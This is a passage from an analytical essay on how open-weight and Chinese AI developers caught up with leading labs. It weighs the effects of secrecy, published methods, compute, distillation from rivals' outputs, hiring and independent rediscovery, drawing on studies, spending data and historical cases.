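Cost may also help explain how long open models took to catch up. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 took about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3, which should have made it much harder to match. The extra training step for o1 was cheap for a developer like DeepSeek that already had a good base model. Chips also improved over the whole period.

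More developers were also trying to catch up, and they had more money. In 2020 few companies thought a large language model was worth tens of millions of dollars. After ChatGPT, investors and governments were eager to pay for one, and by late 2024 at least half a dozen well-equipped developers were working on open models. With more developers trying, the fastest will tend to finish sooner, even if a typical one is no quicker than before.

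Developers have also become better at tuning models for benchmarks, so a matching score in 2025 may mean less than it did in 2022. And followers could collect answers from GPT-4 and later models on a scale that wasn't practical with GPT-3 in 2020.

Finally, the count starts on the day of announcement, but the leader may have had the model for much longer. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Meta matched it about 23 months after training finished. For GPT-3, adding the four-month publication delay given by Rethink Priorities brings the gap to 27 months. There is no comparable date for o1. Epoch AI says its own figures may understate the gap, partly because the leading companies don't always release their best models.

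The table sets an upper limit on how long OpenAI delayed the first open match by withholding details when it announced GPT-4. The delay was less than 16 months, or less than 21 on the stricter count, because even with a complete recipe Meta would have needed months to assemble the chips and data and train the model. For o1 the limit is four months, or eight and a half on the stricter count. OpenAI may have gained more by keeping quiet while it was still developing each model, but followers' release dates can't measure that.

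### The case that secrecy slowed followers

GPT-4 provides most of the evidence. Its announcement showed everyone that such a model was possible and valuable, and money was pouring into the field, but no open model matched it for well over a year. Developers of closed models also took time to catch up. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded, needed almost a year to release Claude 3 Opus, which was about level with the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index.

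Meta also used more compute to catch up. Epoch AI lists 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, 1.8 times its estimate for GPT-4. Methods generally improve, so a later developer should need less compute for the same result. Meta needed more, as one would expect if OpenAI knew something useful that Meta didn't. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the GPT-4 estimate comes from outside OpenAI and Meta chose a simple dense design partly to avoid trouble in training.

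This view can easily account for o1, since most of its method was already public. It is also consistent with the recent figures, which show that the lag on private tests has grown since early 2025 as the leading companies have disclosed less about their reasoning models.

### The case that it made little difference

GPT-3 offers a reason to doubt the value of secrecy. OpenAI's paper described the model almost completely in 2020, but followers still took about two years to match it, mainly because they lacked chips, engineers and a reason to spend the money. The lack of a published description therefore probably wasn't the main obstacle to matching GPT-4 in 2023 either.

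Followers also caught up with GPT-4's efficiency without learning how OpenAI had achieved it. Twenty-one months after GPT-4's announcement, DeepSeek had trained V3 with about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute, and V3 scores 133 on Epoch AI's index to GPT-4's 126. DeepSeek used methods that were public or its own, though OpenAI's outputs may have helped indirectly. Sutskever's account of how much work GPT-4 took also suggests that competitors could catch up without a paper, because they would have to do most of that work even with one.

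The doubters have the stronger case on o1, where a gap of four to eight months leaves little room for a large effect. GPT-4 is less clear. Meta and Anthropic had plenty of money and talent, but knowing OpenAI's architecture, data mixture and settings would very likely have saved them several months. A delay of three to nine months would fit what happened, but that is a guess, and the dates alone can't rule out one month or twelve.

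## What citation and adoption counts show

Developers of open models usually name their methods in their papers and cite the people who introduced them, so researchers can list the important methods and count how many models use each. How quickly open models caught up doesn't show whose methods they used.

### Twenty-six methods in ten models

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, tracked the use of 26 methods in the ten largest language models with enough public documentation. They took the methods from *A Survey of Large Language Models*, keeping those that came at least partly from a company and appeared in at least one of the ten models. The list includes the transformer, mixture of experts, SwiGLU, RoPE, both scaling laws, RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting.

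The ten models were Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher, Chinchilla and AlphaCode, Meta's LLaMA and OPT-175B, the 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, and three Chinese models from Baidu, Huawei and Inspur. The researchers read each model's paper and recorded which of the methods the model used.

| Company | Methods on the list | Adoptions in the ten models | Adoptions per method |
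|---|---|---|---|
| Google, without DeepMind | 14 | 55 | 3.9 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 | 4.3 |

Google leads because it has more entries on the list, though its methods were no more popular than OpenAI's or Meta's. The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as a separate method and who gets credit for it. The 2017 transformer paper accounts for three of Google's entries: the general architecture, the encoder-decoder version, and sinusoidal position encodings. A 2018 Google paper accounts for two more.

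To assign credit, Cottier and his co-authors looked for the earliest paper that seemed to introduce each method. They searched the papers that the survey or any of the ten model papers cited, then the papers those cited, and so on. The earliest paper was sometimes hard to identify. They credited pre-normalization to two Facebook researchers, whose paper had the earliest use in a transformer they could find, but Nvidia's Megatron-LM paper credits GPT-2 and Google's BERT, and OpenAI's GPT-2 paper cites older work on image recognition.

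At least one attribution looks wrong. The list credits instruction tuning to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of March 2022, although Google's FLAN and BigScience's T0 both appeared in 2021. The list also omits software for splitting a model across chips, including Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's ZeRO.

The researchers dropped some methods because they couldn't establish where the methods originated. One was restarting a training run from an earlier saved copy of the model when the loss jumps, as Meta did with OPT-175B. Google reported doing this for PaLM, but the researchers suspected that many other developers did it without saying so.

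GPT-4, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 would have been among the ten largest models, but Cottier and colleagues excluded them because too little was public about their methods. The count therefore leaves out the models most likely to use unpublished methods.

The researchers warn that their choices of methods, origins and models are somewhat arbitrary. If they had left out prompting with worked examples, which they credit to the GPT-3 paper, Meta would have overtaken OpenAI. They also counted methods that a company added in a later version of a model. PaLM, for example, counts as using instruction tuning because Google later released Flan-PaLM.

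The study provides limited evidence about open models. LLaMA and OPT-175B are the only well-known open models among the ten. Four of the others came from Google or DeepMind, so some of the 55 adoptions are Google using its own work. The data end in June 2023, before DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team or Moonshot had released any open-weight models. DeepSeek-V4's sources, which include ByteDance and Moonshot as well as Google, suggest that Chinese companies would have a larger share in a newer count.

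Google would still lead without a few disputed entries. Removing all five entries from the two papers that count more than once would leave it with nine methods, against OpenAI's five.

Paper and citation counts are less informative. One research dataset includes 14,550 AI papers published by Microsoft between 2010 and mid-2023, and 163 by OpenAI. OpenAI's papers averaged 125 citations within about three years, compared with 23 for Microsoft's.

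The citation database also had serious errors. It did not list OpenAI as an affiliation for the GPT-3 paper, but it credited OpenAI with a reprint of the paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, because one of AlexNet's inventors, Ilya Sutskever, had since moved there. That reprint had 18,199 citations, compared with about 20,000 for all of OpenAI's other papers combined. The researchers removed it and added 82 missing OpenAI papers by hand.

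### How much compute the methods saved

An adoption count gives a small change to the feed-forward network as much weight as the transformer itself. To compare the importance of different methods, researchers estimate each method's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same result without it. A gain of 2 means the method halves the compute needed.

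Ho and colleagues used published test results to estimate how much compute the transformer saves. Their data covered 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks, tested on standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law with an extra term for whether a model was a transformer. They estimated that using a transformer cuts the reducible loss, the part that better models can remove, by 4.6%. At a budget of 10^25 FLOP, getting the same improvement by scaling alone would take 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

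The interval is wide because developers tested their models in different ways and many papers omitted details such as the number of parameters. Developers also tended to adopt better methods and larger budgets at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. An earlier comparison that Ho and his co-authors cite found a much larger gain, in which a transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute.

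The researchers estimated from the same data that all improvements in pretraining methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much compute. The transformer accounts for about a fifth of this gain on a logarithmic scale, which is appropriate because successive gains multiply. The researchers also attributed 60 to 95% of the overall improvement in performance to larger models and more data, and 5 to 40% to better methods. A follower who had all the papers but not the chips would therefore have lacked the larger source of improvement.

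Ho's group assumed that the transformer changes the loss by the same proportion at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the transformer's advantage grows with compute. At MIT, they trained small transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, along with LSTMs, the type of recurrent network that was standard before 2017.

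They compared a modern transformer with a "retro" version that had the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule of an early transformer. For each design they fitted

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α),

where C is training compute in FLOP and 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove.

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
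| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the improvements made after 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at any scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. To match a retro transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute C′ such that

39.7 × C′^(−0.067) = 74.9 × C^(−0.089).

Solving for C′ shows that C′/C grows in proportion to C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. In the experiments, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. The researchers estimated a gain of about 77 times at typical 2017 compute budgets.

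They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to a transformer sized by OpenAI's scaling law | 352 | 72% |
| From OpenAI's scaling law to DeepMind's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Smaller changes combined, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Two published advances, Google's transformer and DeepMind's revised scaling law, produced 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. Most of the other changes they tested saved less than half of the compute each, and the savings overlapped. In one test, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the combined changes achieved only 7.9-fold. Some of these changes also make training more stable, which this measure doesn't capture. It also doesn't capture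 the benefits of instruction tuning or of FlashAttention, which saves time without reducing the number of operations.

By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest transformer took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation to the 2023 budget covers a factor of about 65,000. When the researchers changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding fixed the result measured at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the new scaling law still accounted for most of the total. Better settings for LSTMs at large scale might narrow the gap with transformers, but few people have looked for them.

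Gundlach's group calculated the figure of 3.7 for DeepMind's scaling law using DeepMind's published constants, which Epoch AI later corrected. The corrected constants give about 2.4. This shifts some of the credit from DeepMind to Google but leaves the combined share at 88%, because the group derived the transformer's 352 by dividing a larger total by the gain from rescaling.

These results help explain why large developers benefited most from the published methods. At 10^16 FLOP, all the progress up to 2023 may have amounted to a gain of only about 20-fold. The researchers also point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in small experiments. A follower who can afford only small runs may therefore need a richer company to publish results from large runs.

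Estimates of efficiency progress also depend on the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but its gain over ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of 2. By 2026 every serious developer has the transformer, so its large advantage over the LSTM no longer helps one developer catch up with another.

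### Flows between the United States and China

Patents provide a longer record of who builds on whose work. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, identified AI patents with a language model and compared citations between the two countries up to 2023. A simple count would mislead because China has granted so many more patents in recent years, 183,302 in AI in 2023 alone compared with 48,197 in the United States. They therefore used a ratio:

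p = (citations to US patents / number of US patents) / (citations to Chinese patents / number of Chinese patents).

This version is for citations made by Chinese patents. If they make 200 citations to a pool of 1,000 American patents and 300 to a pool of 3,000 Chinese ones, then p = 0.2/0.1 = 2, so they cite the average American patent twice as often as the average Chinese one.

Fang and colleagues found that Chinese and American patents had cited each other increasingly often since about 2005, after allowing for the size of each country's patent pool. Compared with other patents from the same country, Chinese AI patents draw more on American work, while American AI patents draw less on Chinese work. This imbalance is largest in fields that depend on algorithms and data.

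The patent data show the same main direction of learning before 2023 as the adoption study. They are only indirect evidence about language models, because the patents also cover areas such as computer vision, planning and hardware, and language processing is one of the smaller categories. The data also end before most of the Chinese open models appeared.

More recently, WIRED examined more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. According to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), Meta's Llama was a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and Qwen was part of more than 60 papers by American authors. About 3% of the papers were collaborations between institutions in the two countries. The counts show that researchers in each country used the other's models, but not which group relied on them more, since that would require the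 number of papers from each country.

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles and used trained classifiers to separate papers that used a language model from those that only mentioned one. He found 157,446 that used one, dating from January 2023 to June 2026. Among papers that used a single family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026. Qwen reached 22.0%, compared with 8.6% for Llama and 3.0% for DeepSeek.

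Much of Qwen's growth came from China. Among 2026 papers that used only one model family, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of those with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China, after adjusting for differences such as research field. Among papers that compared several families, however, 62.1% included Qwen and 64.6% included GPT, so researchers testing a new technique now tend to include Qwen.

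In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted the names of open models in the titles and abstracts of preprints and got a somewhat different result. American and Chinese researchers mentioned Chinese models at similar rates, and company researchers had only a modest preference for models from their own country. The results probably differ partly because researchers name a model in the title or abstract when they study it, but may leave it out when they only use it as a tool.

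Like download figures, these counts measure the spread of finished models better than the spread of training methods. The experiments can still produce methods that developers in either country adopt.

### Use without citation, and citation without dependence

Jin's group also searched American patents for the names of language models. Llama, ChatGPT and Claude appeared often, but Qwen and DeepSeek were almost absent, even though researchers at American companies wrote about both. The group suspects that lawyers and concerns about regulation discourage companies from naming Chinese models in patents. Timing may be another reason, since an American patent application usually stays secret for 18 months and the Chinese models became popular later than Llama. Either way, companies may be using Chinese models even though published patents rarely name them.

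Citations can also overstate how much a developer needed a paper. Researchers cite work out of courtesy, to compare results, or because they found it after making their own choice. Even when a developer did take a method from a paper, it might have found a good substitute elsewhere. It is hard to decide who invented pre-normalization, which suggests that followers didn't depend on any single paper for it. Followers would also have learned about instruction tuning from BigScience's T0 even if Google hadn't published FLAN.

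Experiments that remove a method come closer to measuring its value, but they don't solve this problem. The gain of 352 compares the transformer with the type of LSTM available in 2012. If Google had never published the transformer, followers in 2023 would probably not have been using that LSTM, because researchers would have kept improving recurrent networks or found another design. The figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on what Google's paper was worth to followers.

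Secret methods also distort the counts. If DeepSeek finds and publishes a method that OpenAI has kept secret, DeepSeek gets all the credit. So as the leading companies publish less, adoption counts will shift towards open developers, whether or not those developers are inventing a larger share of the methods.

The counts also omit most of what the leading companies adopt from their followers. Outsiders can't tell how many of DeepSeek's methods are in the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because those companies don't list their sources as DeepSeek does.

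## Other causes of catch-up: compute, copied outputs and hiring

Besides using published papers, developers of open models bought or rented chips, trained on the answers of closed models, and hired people who had learned the work elsewhere. Anson Ho of Epoch AI asks how a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up with them. It can invent better methods, replicate the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become three times as efficient, the leader is still ten times ahead.

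Ho doubts that poorer companies can out-invent richer ones. A shortage of chips pushes them towards risky ideas that save compute, and he cites DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO as examples of the company's good judgment. But testing ideas also takes compute, and the leaders can pay for the best people. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI, which have the most compute, also produced the transformer, the scaling laws and the first reasoning model.

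### The compute gap

According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025. MiniMax spent $142 million in the first nine months of that year, and Z.ai spent $183 million in the first six. If both kept spending at the same rate for the full year, Anthropic spent about 22 times as much as MiniMax and 11 times as much as Z.ai. The Anthropic figure is less certain because it comes from press reports, while the other two come from stock market filings.

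The breakdown doesn't cover DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, estimated that American companies have 10 to 100 times as much compute, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. The gap is smaller for whole industries. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* cites an investor's estimate that big American technology companies' capital investment was 7.5 times that of Chinese ones in 2025 and will be 6.7 times in 2026.

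Tenfold is therefore a reasonable round number for Chinese developers, but not for every developer of open models. Meta had plenty of chips in 2024 and used more compute for Llama 3.1 405B than OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4.

### Can replication make up for it?

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, but only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. In principle, a follower that knew exactly what to build could skip most of that other work and spend about a tenth as much.

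Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether followers do skip it:

| Company | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

If followers could copy everything, their shares should be far higher than OpenAI's. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's is about twice as high, but much of that comes from an uncertain estimate for one video model. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12% or somewhat more. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

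OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on everything except final runs, while MiniMax spent about $109 million and Z.ai about $189 million. The two followers built competitive models with 2 to 4% of OpenAI's spending on exploration, so something must have saved them a lot of work, possibly papers, copied outputs or simply a narrower range of research. Ho takes the followers' spending as a sign that copied knowledge doesn't spare them the experiments, but the absolute amounts suggest otherwise. The share of a follower's spending that went to exploration doesn't measure how much it would have spent without the papers.

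Another of Ho's reasons is that even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders moved on. This explains why followers stay behind, but not why they would fall further behind. A few months of training, plus some time to work out the method, would add up to roughly the lag that open models have.

Ho also cites economic research on how companies benefit from one another's work, which found that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms with similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. He admits this isn't directly comparable. Market value is a poor measure of what a company has learned, since competitors' research also threatens its sales.

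His best reason is that knowledge flows both ways. The leaders read DeepSeek's papers and hire from universities and smaller companies. They now publish much less than the open developers do, so they may well gain more from the exchange than they give.

One follower, however, apparently did overcome a tenfold gap in compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. That guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training, so the true ratio could be quite different. Ho treats reasoning models as a possible exception because they improved efficiency much more than most innovations do. But he points out that OpenAI, which has plenty of compute, invented them.

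### Training on a competitor's answers

Stanford's Alpaca showed in March 2023 how cheap distillation could be. Researchers spent less than $500 to have an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions with answers, then less than $100 to fine-tune Meta's smallest LLaMA model on them. In a small blind comparison, Alpaca's answers won about as often as the OpenAI model's.

The comparison made Alpaca look better than it was. Two months later, researchers at Berkeley found that models trained this way had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. Human raters liked the answers, but the models improved little on tasks the copied text didn't cover.

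DeepSeek got much better results in 2025 by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's reasoning. Ho gives the scores by size:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
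| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH, a set of competition problems. It scored less than half as high as R1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and only about a third as high on AIME. Distillation transferred routine mathematics well, but harder problems and scientific knowledge needed a larger model.

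DeepSeek needed little data: 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. Ho describes the method as distillation with access to the probabilities R1 gave to every possible token, but DeepSeek reported ordinary fine-tuning on written examples. The difference matters because competitors can usually collect only written answers.

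Ho estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA Diamond and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. These results differ so much that the overall saving is hard to estimate, so he also looks at two broader cases. Olmo 3's developers used distillation along with other methods, so he treats the model's sixfold saving in training tokens as the most that distillation could have contributed. The speed of OpenAI's "mini" models suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

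From this he tentatively concludes that distillation could make a developer several times as efficient across a broad range of skills, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. The evidence is poor. One case measures tokens and the other parameters, and neither converts easily into compute. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models. It also has full access to the model it distills from, which a competitor doesn't have. The mini models are also noticeably worse at recalling facts.

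### Accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Ho assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which gives the amounts in the third column:

| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Approximate tokens | Main targets |
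|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, and grading answers for reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Tool use, programming, images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | Programming and tool use |

MiniMax's collection would be more than 30 times as large as the dataset DeepSeek used to distill R1, easily enough to affect a model's post-training. DeepSeek's collection would be less than half the size of that dataset, so these exchanges can explain little of its progress. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

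Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from account and network data, which outsiders can't check. It competes with all three and used the accusation to argue for the limits on chip exports that it has long supported. It claims their advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much the exchanges improved the companies' own models.

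None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. OpenAI had made similar charges against DeepSeek and others earlier that month in a memo to a congressional committee, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*

In September, Anthropic made a larger claim. It alleged that people linked to Alibaba had collected more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to train Qwen models, as Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports. At 10,000 tokens each, these exchanges would total 1.5 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta's whole training set for the largest LLaMA, though they may have been much shorter. Anthropic also attributed more than 12 million distillation attempts in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. If that is correct, the small figure from February doesn't reflect DeepSeek's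 later activity.

The Chinese government has responded to accusations of distillation more often than the companies have. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. China's foreign ministry replied that the country's progress came from "self-reliance" (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*). In September the commerce ministry called the American claims groundless but defended distillation as a common practice that American companies use too, according to Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

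Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some researchers rejected the charge against Moonshot for lack of evidence and pointed to K3's technical innovations. Both sides could be partly right, because training on Claude's answers could improve K3's programming but wouldn't reveal a new attention design like the one Moonshot published.

### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

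A company can also learn unpublished methods by hiring people who have used them. In a June 2026 Hoover Institution update, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart studied the careers of the 356 people named as authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Those 145 would make up 41% of all 356 authors even if everyone else had spent time abroad.

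Eighty DeepSeek authors had an American affiliation at some point, but few of them can have learned frontier methods in an American AI company. The original study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), found 49 such authors, 31 of whom had spent just one year in the United States. The 49 were spread over 65 institutions, including universities, hospitals and technology companies, and no institution had more than three of them.

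Even these figures may be too high. The study took career histories from OpenAlex, a database of publications that can mix up people with the same name. The data show DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although he studied in Hangzhou and built his companies there. They also list a children's hospital in Boston and a drug company among the authors' current employers.

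Most of DeepSeek's staff must have learned their work in China, from papers, courses, released code, colleagues and their own experiments. That makes publication more important to DeepSeek than recruitment from American companies. But a few people can have more influence than a head count shows. Only 10 of the 31 authors who appear on all seven papers have purely Chinese careers, and a single engineer from OpenAI or Google could save a team months of failed experiments. Other followers may also depend more on hiring than DeepSeek does.

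### Apportioning the credit

Compute, methods and copied outputs multiply one another. In rough terms,

effective compute = compute × efficiency of methods × gain from copied outputs.

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 11 months to reach the leader's present level if it learned all the leader's methods immediately and its compute grew as fast as OpenAI's. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain for pretraining between 2014 and 2023, or about threefold a year. Together, these rates would increase the follower's effective compute about twelvefold a year.

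Open models have recently trailed by about five to seven months. The calculation gives a similar lag, about six months, if copied outputs make the follower three times as efficient. But it gives the same answer without any copying if the compute gap is only a little over threefold. Better post-training would also shorten the lag, since the threefold yearly gain doesn't include post-training. The lag alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

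No one can divide the credit for catch-up into fixed percentages, because each cause changes the value of the others. The more compute a developer has, the more the transformer saves. Training on R1's answers improved Qwen2.5 as much as it did because Alibaba had already pretrained the model with published methods and many chips. A follower needed the papers to build a good model to train on Claude's answers, and it needed chips to make much use of the papers or the answers.

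The timing suggests that published papers contributed more to the early progress than copied outputs did. Meta's OPT and LLaMA, BigScience's BLOOM and Tsinghua's GLM-130B all appeared before Alpaca, and their developers pretrained them on ordinary text with published methods. Copied outputs could have made a large difference only later, and mainly in post-training, where the leaders had also become more secretive.

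## Independent rediscovery and how much time secrecy buys

A follower that can't read about a method, copy its results or hire someone who knows it may still discover the method independently. Secrecy then keeps the method from the follower only until that discovery. Suppose OpenAI finds a training method in January and a competitor would find it without help in July. Keeping the method secret gives OpenAI at most six months, and less if the competitor would have needed some of that time to put a published version to use.

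### How often people discover the same thing twice

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010) writes that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railroad. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place.

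Another sociologist, Robert Merton, went further in 1961. He proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, made independently by more than one person, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his examples, the British scientist Henry Cavendish, who left many unpublished findings that others later rediscovered. Cavendish had found a version of Ohm's law, which relates voltage to electric current, by 1781, but Georg Ohm didn't publish it until 1827.

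Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they can't tell how many people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. If few enough people work on a problem, it may stay unsolved for a long time.

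Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that estimate the rate, which can't be calculated from a list of coincidences because such a list leaves out discoveries that only one person made. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten to a result was about 2.5% per project. Structural biologists register protein models before publishing them, so their records show when two teams had worked on the same protein. This happened with 2.9% of proteins. Among American patents, the rate was only about 0.02%.

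Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher abandoned an idea. If other people have a 2 to 3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody publishes it in 20 years is 54 to 67% (0.97^20 to 0.98^20). An ordinary secret could therefore last for decades. But Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas people know will be big. A cheaper way to train language models is such an idea, and many well-paid people are looking for one.

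Publication also prevents some rediscoveries that would otherwise have happened, because the people most able to find the result independently read about it and work on something else.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

We can measure how long a secret lasted only if its owner later reveals when it found the method. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, did this for public-key cryptography. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In an internal report of January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ argued that this was unnecessary, because the recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep another private for unlocking them.

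Ellis had no mathematical operation that would do this. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in November 1973. It works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. Their colleague Malcolm Williamson soon worked out a related way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

Academics found all of this independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea, with a method like Williamson's, in November 1976. This was almost seven years after Ellis had the idea. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially Cocks's method in April 1977, about three years and five months after Cocks did. GCHQ did not reveal its work until December 1997.

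The academics had no leak to work from and no product showing that the goal was reachable. The developers who replicated o1 had such a product, so the three to seven years in the cryptography case is probably a generous estimate of how long secrecy delays rediscovery of an AI method whose results are on sale.

Another cryptographic secret lasted much longer, at least 16 years. IBM researchers knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept it secret at the request of the NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990.

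### Methods that two AI groups found

Speculative decoding speeds up a language model's writing. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in a single pass. If the small model gave a guessed token the probability q and the large one gives it p, the program keeps the guess with probability

min(1, p/q).

The program thus keeps 80% of guesses with q = 0.5 and p = 0.4. When it rejects a guess, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the small model underrated. This procedure gives the final text exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

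A team at Google published this method on 30 November 2022, and a team at DeepMind published it on 2 February 2023 with the same rule for deciding which guesses to keep. Each reported that it made text generation at least twice as fast. If Google had kept the method secret, DeepMind's paper would still have made it public nine weeks later. The two companies had the same owner, though, so their researchers may have had more ideas in common than competitors usually do.

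Instruction tuning is a similar case. BigScience published T0 about six weeks after Google published FLAN.

Scaling laws were public before most people acted on them. In December 2017, Baidu published power laws for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. OpenAI published its own scaling laws 25 months later. This wasn't a rediscovery, because the basic regularity was already in print, and for the same reason OpenAI could have gained only limited time by staying silent in 2020. A competitor would still have lacked the constants for transformers, the (mistaken) rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, and OpenAI's willingness to bet on the result.

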